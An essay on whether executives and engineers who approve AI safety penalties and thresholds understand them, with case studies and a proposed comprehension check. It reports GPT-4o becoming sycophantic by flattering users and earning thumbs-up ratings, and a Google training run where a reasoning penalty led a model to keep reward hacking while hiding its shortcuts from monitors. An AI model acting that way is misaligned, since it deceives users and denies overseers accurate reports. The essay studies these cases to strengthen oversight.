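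The method could still help check whether an approver understands an existing setting, because a disagreement about one case is easy to discuss. Suppose a board member thinks the file agent should decline the 500-point job, but the objective scores accepting it higher. Either the penalty is wrong or the board member wants something different from what the company intends.

### Differences between these tests and real approvals

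The tasks in these experiments were small. Siu and colleagues' longest rule had 49 symbols and Hurley and colleagues' had 97, and in both games the opponents stood still. A company's training objective or release threshold depends on many more circumstances, which should make it harder to judge. However, Hurley and colleagues' participants spent about two to four minutes on each rule, whereas an approver can take days, ask an engineer questions and request a simulation.

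Few of the participants were professionals, and the experiments on logical rules and *ε* did not specifically recruit people who approve safety settings at work. The experts in formal methods were the closest match for engineers, but only 13 took part in the capture-the-flag experiment and seven in the follow-up. Their results suggest that technical training does not remove the problem, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often a company's own specialists would miss a bad setting. The experiments provide even less evidence about board members.

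The participants also had little to lose. Siu and colleagues paid 67 cents for each correct answer and a bonus for the highest score, and Hurley and colleagues paid two dollars per correct answer, but no one suffered if a participant accepted a flawed rule. Real consequences might make approvers more careful. They might also make approvers more likely to accept a bad setting, since an approver who rejects a setting may have to explain a delay to colleagues, while the harm from a bad setting may never be traced to the person who approved it.

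Finally, half of the rules in the capture-the-flag experiment were sound, and participants had no experience of how often such rules failed. At a company, engineers have usually worked on a setting before it reaches the approver, so most proposals are probably acceptable. If 95 out of 100 were acceptable, an approver who signed all of them would be right 95% of the time but would catch none of the five bad ones. A long record of approvals that turned out well would therefore be poor evidence that the approver could recognise a bad setting.

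## Cases in which an approved limit or penalty was misread

A few organisations have left good records of what approvers saw before they agreed to a setting. JPMorgan, OpenAI and Google each described a limit or penalty whose effect somebody misjudged or could easily have misjudged. The US Census Bureau's choice of *ε* for the 2020 census is a useful comparison because it caused a serious dispute, although there is no sign that the people who chose the number misunderstood it.

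### JPMorgan's value-at-risk limit, 2012

Value at risk is an estimate of the loss that a set of investments should exceed only rarely, in JPMorgan's case on about one trading day in 20. The bank's chief investment office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million. In January 2012 the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the larger one. Its traders in London were rapidly adding to a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts.

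The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the approvals from emails and interviews in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Risk staff asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They said that the investment office was the main cause of the excess, and that an improved model, due within days, would cut the office's figure by an estimated 44%, to $57 million. Dimon replied "I approve," and Hogan also agreed.

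The new model came into use at the end of January. For the same day's investments, it gave a value at risk of $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model, which put the office well within its limit. The office kept buying, and the net size of the portfolio rose from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

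Dimon's two-word reply doesn't show what he took the request to mean. The request made it easy to think the problem would soon go away, since it presented the new model as the reason the higher limit could be temporary. One question would have tested that reading: "When the figure falls from $132 million to $66 million overnight, how much less can the portfolio lose?" The correct answer is "no less," because a new model changes the estimate and not the investments. An executive who saw this would have had reason to ask which of the two models was wrong.

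Value at risk does not show how much the office could lose on the one day in 20 when losses exceed the estimate, so a limit on it does not cap losses. Another of the bank's measures gave a much better indication of the danger. Early in 2012 it projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a risk manager in the investment office dismissed the result as "garbage".

Questions about meaning would not have exposed the model's worst known fault, an error in a spreadsheet formula. According to the bank's own inquiry, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula would give 10/210,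 or about 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5%. The error probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices moved, which lowered its value-at-risk figure.

The bank's Model Review Group had approved this model. The task force found that the group had concentrated on the method and on test results that the investment office supplied. Calculating a single row of the spreadsheet by hand would have revealed the fault. A useful check is therefore to have specialists reproduce a number and executives explain what follows from it.

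JPMorgan went back to the old model that May. It had told investors in April that the office's average value at risk for the first quarter was $67 million, and it now put the average at $129 million. In *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from July, the bank conceded that the office's judgement had been poor and that scrutiny had not kept up. It later listed better model governance among its remedies.

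The task force's account of senior people calls for some caution because the bank was investigating itself. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the report calls its views on Dimon "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The report did find that Dimon could have better tested his reliance on what he was told, and the bank halved his pay for 2012. The Senate subcommittee had no such conflict of interest, and the figures for the limits and the model come from the bank's internal documents.

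### OpenAI's reward signals, April 2025

OpenAI's case concerns the weights in a training objective, which are similar to a penalty parameter. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

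OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and approved its April update. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals help determine how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information.

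Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal gives an honest reply 10 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 4 points towards flattery. After any one change the honest reply still leads by 6 points, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 2. Someone who approved the changes one at a time would see no problem.

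OpenAI did test the combined model before release. The people who decided on the launch, whom the company does not name, had three kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests that the company used for launch decisions measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model thought that it "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

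The approvers gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and launched. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

They seem to have taken the trial as evidence that the model was good for its users. But if the update had made the model flatter people, the trial would probably have shown much the same thing, since people often like flattery. The model was also judged in the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new signal rewarded. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well on them whether or not its advice has improved. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable.

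An approver who could explain this would have known that only the testers' impressions helped show whether the model was more sycophantic than the last one. The approver might still have launched, because the impressions were vague and OpenAI had no measurement to compare them with. An honest answer to the question would have been that nobody had checked. As with Xuan and colleagues' explanations, it was hard to notice what the evidence left open.

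The company noticed the problem within two days of the release. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also changed its approval process, promising to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes give approvers better evidence and more reason to act on doubts, but they don't include asking approvers what the evidence means.

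OpenAI hedged about the cause, writing that the changes "may have played a part". Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so ignorance of the general risk cannot explain the launch.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning, October 2026

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff or monitoring software can read it for signs of misbehaviour. One kind is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. For instance, a program that recognises the examples in a test and returns the expected answers can pass the test but fail on all other inputs.

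*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. The report adds that the run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

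An approver who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the penalty was working. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
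|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this rough calculation, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% fall is much larger because it counts words, and a model that describes a shortcut once instead of three times uses fewer of those words without taking fewer shortcuts.

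The penalty could produce this result because the model could avoid losing points either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Google also examined a comparable run in which the scorer could not see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty itself caused the model to stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

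A good question for an approver would be: "Mentions of shortcuts have fallen by 61%. What else would you need to know before concluding that the model takes fewer of them?" The approver would need to know how often shortcuts appear in the solutions. Anyone who understands that a penalty applies only to what the scorer detects should be able to work this out without having heard of the Google run.

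Somebody presumably approved a penalty for shortcuts, but nobody meant it to apply to the model's reasoning, as it accidentally did. If an examiner had asked which parts of the model's output the penalty covered, the approver might have answered "only the solution". That answer might have matched the answer key, but it would have been wrong. A comprehension check can compare a person's beliefs with the documents, but to find a mistake like this one, someone has to compare the documents with the program that runs.

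### The Census Bureau's choice of epsilon, 2021

In June 2021 the Census Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior officials, set *ε* for the population figures that American states use to redraw their electoral districts. A smaller *ε* means more noise in the figures and more privacy. The committee chose 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing, for a total of 19.61.

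The committee members had unusually good information about how the number would affect accuracy. Bureau staff had applied the method to the 2010 census at several settings and published the results, so anyone could compare them with the 2010 figures. Early versions used a total of 4.5, and one in April 2021 used 12.2. Demographers, state officials, civil rights groups and others studied these versions and complained where the noise spoiled figures they needed. The committee then chose a higher total than any of those versions had used.

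The Bureau also stated its aim in terms that people can check without knowing the mathematics. In areas with at least 500 people, it wanted the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be within five percentage points of the counted share at least 95% of the time. Similar translations helped the participants in Nanayakkara and colleagues' study, and this one gives a committee member a specific target to accept or reject.

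It is much harder to explain what the number means for privacy. Going from 12.2 to 19.61 raises *ε* by about 61%, but it multiplies the worst-case factor, *e*^*ε*, by about 1,650, to around 330 million. (The Bureau's version of the guarantee also allows a very small probability of exceeding the factor.) Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues' formula for the risk of exposure would give more than 99.999% at either setting, so neither setting provides much of a worst-case guarantee.

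Real attackers know less than the one assumed in that formula. The Bureau also divided the total among many tables and levels of geography, so any single figure for a small area carried much more noise than a reader would expect from the total. A fair question about privacy would therefore have to concern a particular table and attacker, and someone could know the figure of 19.61 and the definition of *ε* without being able to answer it.

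Criticism came mainly from people who wanted more accurate data. Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing among other things that the noise would give it false figures for redrawing its districts. A federal court declined to block the method that June. Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, simulated redistricting with the Bureau's demonstration data and found that the Bureau's method tended to undercount people in precincts that were mixed by race or party. Part of the cause was the processing done after the noise is added, which removes impossible results such as negative populations.

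The Bureau defended the method with an experiment on the 2010 census. Its staff had used the published tables to reconstruct individual records, matched them with commercial data, and correctly identified about 17% of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that many of the reconstructed records could have matched real people by chance.

None of this suggests that the committee misunderstood its choice. Many of the critics were statisticians who understood *ε* well, but they still disagreed with the Bureau about how great the privacy risk was and how much accuracy was worth giving up to reduce it. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and the economist Ian Schmutte had argued in 2019 that the balance between privacy and accuracy is a choice for society. Technical staff can work out which combinations are possible, but they can't use mathematics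 alone to choose among them. A comprehension check could have shown whether committee members understood the tradeoff, but it could not have settled the dispute. Members should not be marked down on such a check for failing to persuade critics such as Alabama.

The Bureau's process also differed from those at JPMorgan and OpenAI because the committee saw what several settings would have done to real data before it chose, and people with an interest in finding faults had months to look for them.

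### How often users approve what AI agents ask to do

Cases like these are rare, but people who use AI agents approve requests all day. An agent that writes software may ask permission to edit a file, install a package or run a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of such requests.

The approval rate doesn't by itself show that users fail to understand what they approve. Some surely click without reading, but careful users would probably approve at a similar rate if the agent mostly made sensible requests. They have just given it a job, and most of its requests are ordinary steps towards finishing it.

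Suppose two people each receive 1,000 requests and should refuse 50 of them. One reads the requests and refuses all 50, along with 20 harmless ones. The other refuses 70 at random, and on average stops three or four of the bad ones. Both approve 93% of the requests. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were bad, for example by planting a few that no informed user should accept.

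Users can also choose a safety setting that approves the agent's actions in advance, letting it act without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of the coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

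Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, and it means a person's approval rate can rise to 100% while their supervision improves. Interruptions don't measure understanding either, because a user may interrupt to correct a misunderstanding, to add a detail or to stop an agent that is too slow. A more direct test would be to show users a few commands and ask which ones the agent would now run without approval.

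### What these cases cannot establish

The questions proposed for JPMorgan, OpenAI and Google are easy to write now that everyone knows what happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. In April 2025 an examiner at OpenAI might have asked about invented facts or dangerous advice but not flattery. To find out whether a check works, a company would have to write its questions before anyone knew the outcome.

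Disasters also leave much better records than ordinary approvals. The Senate subcommittee investigated JPMorgan because the bank had lost billions, and no one held hearings about banks that raised a limit that year and made money. Suppose 1,000 approvals led to four disasters, and the approvers had misread the setting in all four. If approvers also misread 900 of the 996 harmless settings, misreading would be only slightly more common in the disasters than in the rest. If they misread only 50, misreading would be a strong warning sign. The cases don't show how many harmless settings were misread. Google's run is a partial exception because it harmed nobody and the company chose to describe it, but companies choose which mistakes to publish.

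People may approve a bad setting even when they understand it. JPMorgan's investment office wanted its new model quickly because the office was over its risk limit. The bank's task force found some evidence that this pressure led the Model Review Group to rush its review and may have made it more willing to overlook flaws. According to the Senate subcommittee, the office and its traders broke various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Staff who see so many warnings go by without consequences learn that limits are negotiable, and understanding value at risk better would not have changed that.

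OpenAI's approvers had heard that some testers were uneasy, and they had a popular update ready to release. A comprehension check might have made them take the unease more seriously, or they might have answered every question correctly and launched anyway. The company's account doesn't show which was more likely, because nobody recorded what the approvers believed before they decided. If each approver had first written down a short prediction, such as how users would react to the model and which result would change their mind, a later investigator would have had evidence to use.

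## How a comprehension check for AI approvers could be run, and the objections to it

The comprehension check described below is a proposal. Medicine, airport security and laboratory research have used its parts separately, but no developer, regulator or researcher appears to have combined them or tried them on the executives and engineers who approve AI safety settings, such as penalties and thresholds.

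### Related proposals

The closest plan comes from Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that AI now writes most new code at the leading developers and that staff cannot read it all closely. Under their plan, independent auditors would choose a piece of research work, call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for up to about 90 minutes. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. If nobody in the group could explain an important part of the work, the company would pause any release that depended on it until somebody could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that makes development depend on evidence that staff understand the work, and they have not yet run a pilot.

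Their audit would need changes to suit approvers. A team passes if at least one member can answer each question, but each approver signs separately. Team members also explain their own work, while an approver has to judge a setting someone else chose.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human oversight becomes a formality when people's understanding falls below a minimum level. They expect oversight to fail abruptly at that point, because routine work hides the gap in understanding until something unusual happens. They support this with argument rather than measurement, and as Bodkin and colleagues point out, they do not specify how an AI developer should apply the minimum.

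Regulators face a similar problem with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to test compliance. A checklist is cheap but may record only that overseers have had training. An experiment can show whether overseers catch errors, but it takes money and expertise. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published while the EU was still debating the Act, favoured compulsory randomised trials for high-risk systems, but Article 14 does not require them. The check proposed here falls between a checklist and an experiment, since approvers have to solve problems but the company does not have to run a research study.

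### Preparing the questions

A specialist first translates the setting into outcomes that an approver can picture. For a penalty, these include the highest risk the objective allows on a typical task and the number of harms expected from a month of planned work. For an alarm threshold, they include the number of false alarms for each real one. A second specialist repeats the calculation from the file that the training program will read, in case the file differs from the briefing.

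Even specialists struggle without this translation. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, six of the 11 specialists did no better than chance at choosing between reward functions when they had no score to guide them. One found it hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six participants spent longer on the task without the score than with it, and still did worse.

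Next, the specialist lists the few facts that would change the decision. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what it concerns and what it is for, so a director and an engineer should get different lists. To choose the facts, the specialist can ask whether someone who believed the opposite would decide differently. A director who thought that a penalty ruled out harm might well decide differently, so the director's list should include the fact that it doesn't. The name of the training algorithm probably belongs only on the engineer's list. Four or five facts should be enough for one setting. Whoever briefs the approver should not see the questions, or they may teach the answers.

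### Questioning the approver

The examiner begins with teach-back. Approvers should not pass on this alone, since people can repeat a correction without understanding it.

The examiner then sets prediction items, which ask what the setting will make the system do in cases the approver has not seen. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked, without explaining the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. An examiner could similarly show an approver some tasks that the objective favours and some that it does not, then ask about new ones. Approvers could use the briefing paper and a calculator, as they would for a real decision, but should work without colleagues or AI models.

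Other items present a proposed setting for the approver to accept or reject. Some of these settings are deliberately flawed. The examiner tells approvers that some are flawed, but not how many.

Approvers also state how sure they are of each answer before they learn the result. Of ten answers that someone gives with 90% confidence, about nine should be right. If only five are, colleagues should not skip a second look just because that person is certain. The examiner should deal first with wrong answers that the approver was confident about.

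### Retesting and keeping a record

Approvers need to see their results straight away, because in Chromik and colleagues' experiment, taking a test did not reduce people's overconfidence until they saw their scores. The examiner explains each wrong answer and then sets new questions on the same facts, with different numbers and circumstances. The company also needs a deputy who has already passed, in case the approver fails again.

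The company keeps the questions, answers, confidence ratings and corrections with the version of the setting they concern. Manheim and Homewood want organisations to state clearly how they supervise an AI system and why. This log would also preserve the kind of evidence that was missing after OpenAI's launch in April 2025.

The company repeats the check whenever the setting changes or something else, such as a higher reward per task, changes the setting's effect. Repeating it every year would also help against forgetting. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI is now taking over the work that gave them that practice. Engineers who let a model write their training configurations may therefore need the yearly check as much as directors do.

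### Who should examine

The examiner should understand the setting well, have had no part in choosing it and gain nothing from its approval. Bodkin and colleagues would bar auditors from examining work they had contributed to or supervised, rotate them between teams and let a review board hear appeals. They designed their audits for outsiders to conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand, but the same evaluators could do it.

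Two examiners should grade each spoken explanation separately before they compare notes. In a pilot, Bodkin and colleagues would want examiners to agree at least 90% of the time. Prediction items are easier to mark because someone has calculated the answers in advance.

### Three questions about a penalty of 100

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each task it completes, loses 100 for each harm it causes and scores 0 for declining. The company wants it to decline any task with more than a 1% chance of harm. An examiner might ask these questions.

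| Question | Model answer | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is offered 10,000 tasks, each with a 0.5% chance of harm. What does the objective favour, and with what result? | Attempting all of them. Each scores half a point on average, and about 50 will cause harm. | Declining them, because one harm costs 100 times what a task earns. |
| How many harms will the agent cause next month? | The briefing does not give enough information. The number depends on how many tasks come in and how risky they are. | One for every 100 tasks. |
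| Engineers want to raise the reward to 5 points per task and keep the penalty at 100. Would you sign? | No. The objective would then favour tasks with up to a 5% chance of harm. Keeping the limit at 1% takes a penalty of 500. | Yes, because the penalty has not changed. |

Each wrong answer needs a different correction. Someone who expects the agent to decline the 10,000 tasks has compared the penalty with the reward but ignored how unlikely each harm is. Someone who predicts one harm per 100 tasks has mistaken the highest risk the agent would accept for a forecast of how often harm will occur. People who have memorised "one divided by the penalty" without learning when it applies will get the question about the higher reward wrong. To retest them, the examiner could return the reward to 1 point but deduct 4 points for declining, which also moves the indifference point to 5%.

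The wrong answers in the table are guesses based on the errors people made in experiments. A company should try the questions on staff who do not approve settings and rewrite any that competent engineers get wrong because of the wording.

### Why flawed settings need their own pass mark

Three questions are too few to measure how reliably an approver spots bad settings, so approvers could also take a longer test once a year, with 20 proposed settings, ten of them flawed. The table shows how different people might score.

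| Approver | Sound settings accepted, out of 10 | Flawed settings rejected, out of 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Guesses by tossing a coin (on average) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Accepts every sound setting but misses four flaws | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Makes two mistakes of each kind | 8 | 8 | 16 |

With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time. But someone who approved all ten sound settings and four of the ten flawed ones would also pass, and affirmation bias makes that pattern of mistakes likely. The test should therefore require at least eight correct answers on the flawed settings, and at least eight on the sound ones so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. A guesser would then pass about 0.3% of the time.

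Some wrong answers might justify failing an approver regardless of their total score. British rules require firms that sell cryptoassets to assess whether a product is appropriate for the customer. According to Global Relay's *Crypto firms need to improve compliance outcomes says FCA*, the regulator's guidance suggests that firms consider which wrong answers reveal a basic misunderstanding of an important risk. For AI approvers, an obvious example would be accepting a setting in the belief that a penalty forbids harm rather than just discouraging it.

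Under the guidance, firms that allow unlimited attempts should also consider at what point repeated failure rules a customer out. Repeated attempts would weaken a test for approvers too. Someone who catches 70% of flaws on average has about a 38% chance of catching at least eight out of ten flaws on one test. With three attempts, the chance of doing so at least once rises to about 76%.

Airport security gives an idea of how long a test needs to be. X-ray machines at many airports add images of weapons and bombs to pictures of real bags to test whether staff notice them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such images and the responses of 728 screeners at one European airport. It measured reliability, which is how consistently the scores separate stronger performers from weaker ones, on a scale from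 0 to 1. Scores reached 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, after about 100 images per screener. They took an average of 214 images to reach 0.8, the level the paper recommends if a score has consequences for the person.

A 20-image test would have a reliability of only about 0.3, according to the formula that fitted the data on screeners. A test of settings could be more reliable if approvers differ more in ability than screeners do. Even so, a 20-item test is better suited to finding people who accept nearly everything than to ranking directors. The company could pool each approver's results over several years to get a more reliable score.

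A test in which half of the settings are flawed may also make approvers unusually alert. People are worse at spotting things that seldom appear, and at the airport only 2.9% of bags carried a projected threat. A company could make the test more realistic by occasionally putting a flawed setting in an approver's ordinary paperwork. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for people who use AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies use to test staff, and warn that planted mistakes could cause real harm, upset staff or make people distrust good advice. The examiner should therefore reveal a planted setting as soon as the approver has decided, before any program can use it, and explain why it was there.

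### Relying on experts

Directors approve many things they could not have worked out themselves, and they may be right to trust a competent safety team. Manheim and Homewood cite management research that found a board cannot control, monitor and oversee a company at once. On this view, testing directors on penalties wastes their time.

Directors can still rely on experts under this check. A director does not have to derive the indifference point, but should know what it means for the people the system might harm and when to ask for more information. Naming the missing information can count as a correct answer. If a director cannot do this, the signature adds nothing to the safety team's recommendation, and it would be more honest to let the team decide. But technical expertise alone is not enough to decide how many harms are acceptable, just as it was not enough to resolve the Census Bureau's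 dispute, and whoever makes that decision has to understand the team's estimates.

### Gaming, coaching and refusal

Organisations have already gamed compulsory tests of understanding. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reviewed crypto firms' compliance with its rules and found multiple cases that fell short. The consulting firm PwC reports that some firms' assessments guided customers to the "correct" answers, while others asked customers to rate their own knowledge. These firms stood to lose a sale if a customer failed. A team waiting to start a training run would have a similar reason to help its approver pass, so the team should not run the check itself.

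New questions make it harder to memorise answers. A program can generate penalty items with different rewards, risks and costs for declining, and calculate the answers. Approvers could still prepare by learning the calculation, but that is what the check is meant to achieve. Reusing questions is riskier. The airport's screeners detected more and more of the projected images over four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images.

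Bodkin and colleagues would give staff little notice of an audit, to prevent cramming. Short notice makes less sense before an approval, since the approver is supposed to study the setting before signing. Short notice would suit the yearly repeat, which is meant to show what people have retained.

Senior people may also refuse to take a test. Nuclear operators sit examinations because they cannot run a reactor without a licence, and a company could similarly require approvers to pass a test before they can approve settings. This would be hard to enforce against a chief executive who controls the examiner's job, which is another reason to prefer outside examiners. Bodkin and colleagues would keep audit failures out of performance reviews, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know. An approver who fails would still lose the power to approve for a while, so some embarrassment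 is unavoidable.

### Urgent decisions

Directors should be tested before an emergency, because companies sometimes have to act within hours, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out critical capabilities in its Astra model. Early testing is possible because thresholds exist long before a model reaches them. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study took two to four minutes per rule, and at that rate the 20-setting test would take 40 to 80 minutes a year. Bodkin and colleagues' more thorough audits would take much more time. They estimate that a three-month pilot of about 22 audits would need roughly 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 hours from the developer's staff.

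In a real emergency, a company could let anyone with authority pause a system without passing the check, but still require people to pass before starting a system or loosening its limits. It would have to decide beforehand which pauses are safe, since pausing a system that a hospital depends on could be dangerous. If an approval could not wait for the check, the company could have it expire after 48 hours unless the approver passed by then.

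### False assurance

A company whose approvers have all passed the check may feel safer than it should. Buser and colleagues compared airport screeners' scores on projected images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests, but as a group they found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images. If the same is true of approvers, test scores will help compare them but will exaggerate how many flawed settings they catch in practice.

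Good oversight also requires more than knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes overseers who face too much material, play several roles at once and work with badly designed tools. An approver who passed the check in a quiet room could still miss a flaw on page 40 of a report that arrived an hour before the meeting. The log should therefore record how much material the approver had to review for the real decision and how much time they had to do it, and the company should not use the fact that everyone passed as a reason to drop another safeguard.

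### Incentives

An approver may understand what a setting will do and sign anyway, because refusing would delay a launch. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that people who oversee AI may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and a comprehension test addresses only competence. This objection is close to decisive for a company that punishes refusals, because its approvers would still have an incentive to accept a setting after learning what is wrong with it.

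Testing may improve incentives slightly. An approver whose answers are on file cannot later claim they didn't know that a penalty allowed 50 harms. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to defer to automation.

The same file could help a company blame an individual for a decision its leaders pushed through. Lin and colleagues warn that human oversight can end up protecting an institution by giving it someone to blame. A company that tests its approvers should therefore protect those who refuse to sign, and record each refusal and how it responded.

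### Alternatives to testing approvers

Companies could reduce what approvers need to know by stating limits as outcomes. A director can see, without calculating anything, what "at most 600 harms per million tasks" permits. Someone still has to define a harm, look for harms that the scorer misses and notice when the total nears the limit. The director would need to understand those arrangements, but they are much closer to ordinary management than an indifference point is.

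Simplifying the settings may help overseers less than expected. Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm only if it reflects a concept they recognise, the concept holds together as a single idea, and the algorithm applies it as they would. Participants accurately predicted even some algorithms based on large language models, because these met all three conditions. When an algorithm failed just one condition, participants' accuracy was close to chance, even if the algorithm only counted certain terms. A familiar rule such as "never delete a customer's file without asking" may therefore be easier to predict than a short formula, even if the software that enforces the rule is complicated.

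Independent reviewers can find technical faults that few directors would notice, and a company that can afford only one safeguard should probably hire them rather than test its board. They can establish that a penalty allows a 1% risk, but someone with authority still has to decide whether to accept it. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Bodkin and colleagues point out that reviewers depend on a few developers for voluntary access, which casts doubt on how freely they can report failures.

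A trial run would let approvers see what a setting does before they sign. The company could train a small model with the proposed penalty and show the approver a sample of its behaviour. A small sample may be enough. Muslimani and colleagues found that in their grid game, scores based on 12 varied examples closely tracked scores based on 1,200. But they caution that trial runs need a lot of computing, and that engineers can end up tuning a reward function to one training method or test environment.

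Trial runs can easily miss rare harms. If each task carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, a trial of 1,000 tasks will produce no harm about 37% of the time, and a trial of 3,000 tasks will produce none about 5% of the time. Before relying on a trial without harm, an approver should be able to say roughly how large a risk it could have missed.
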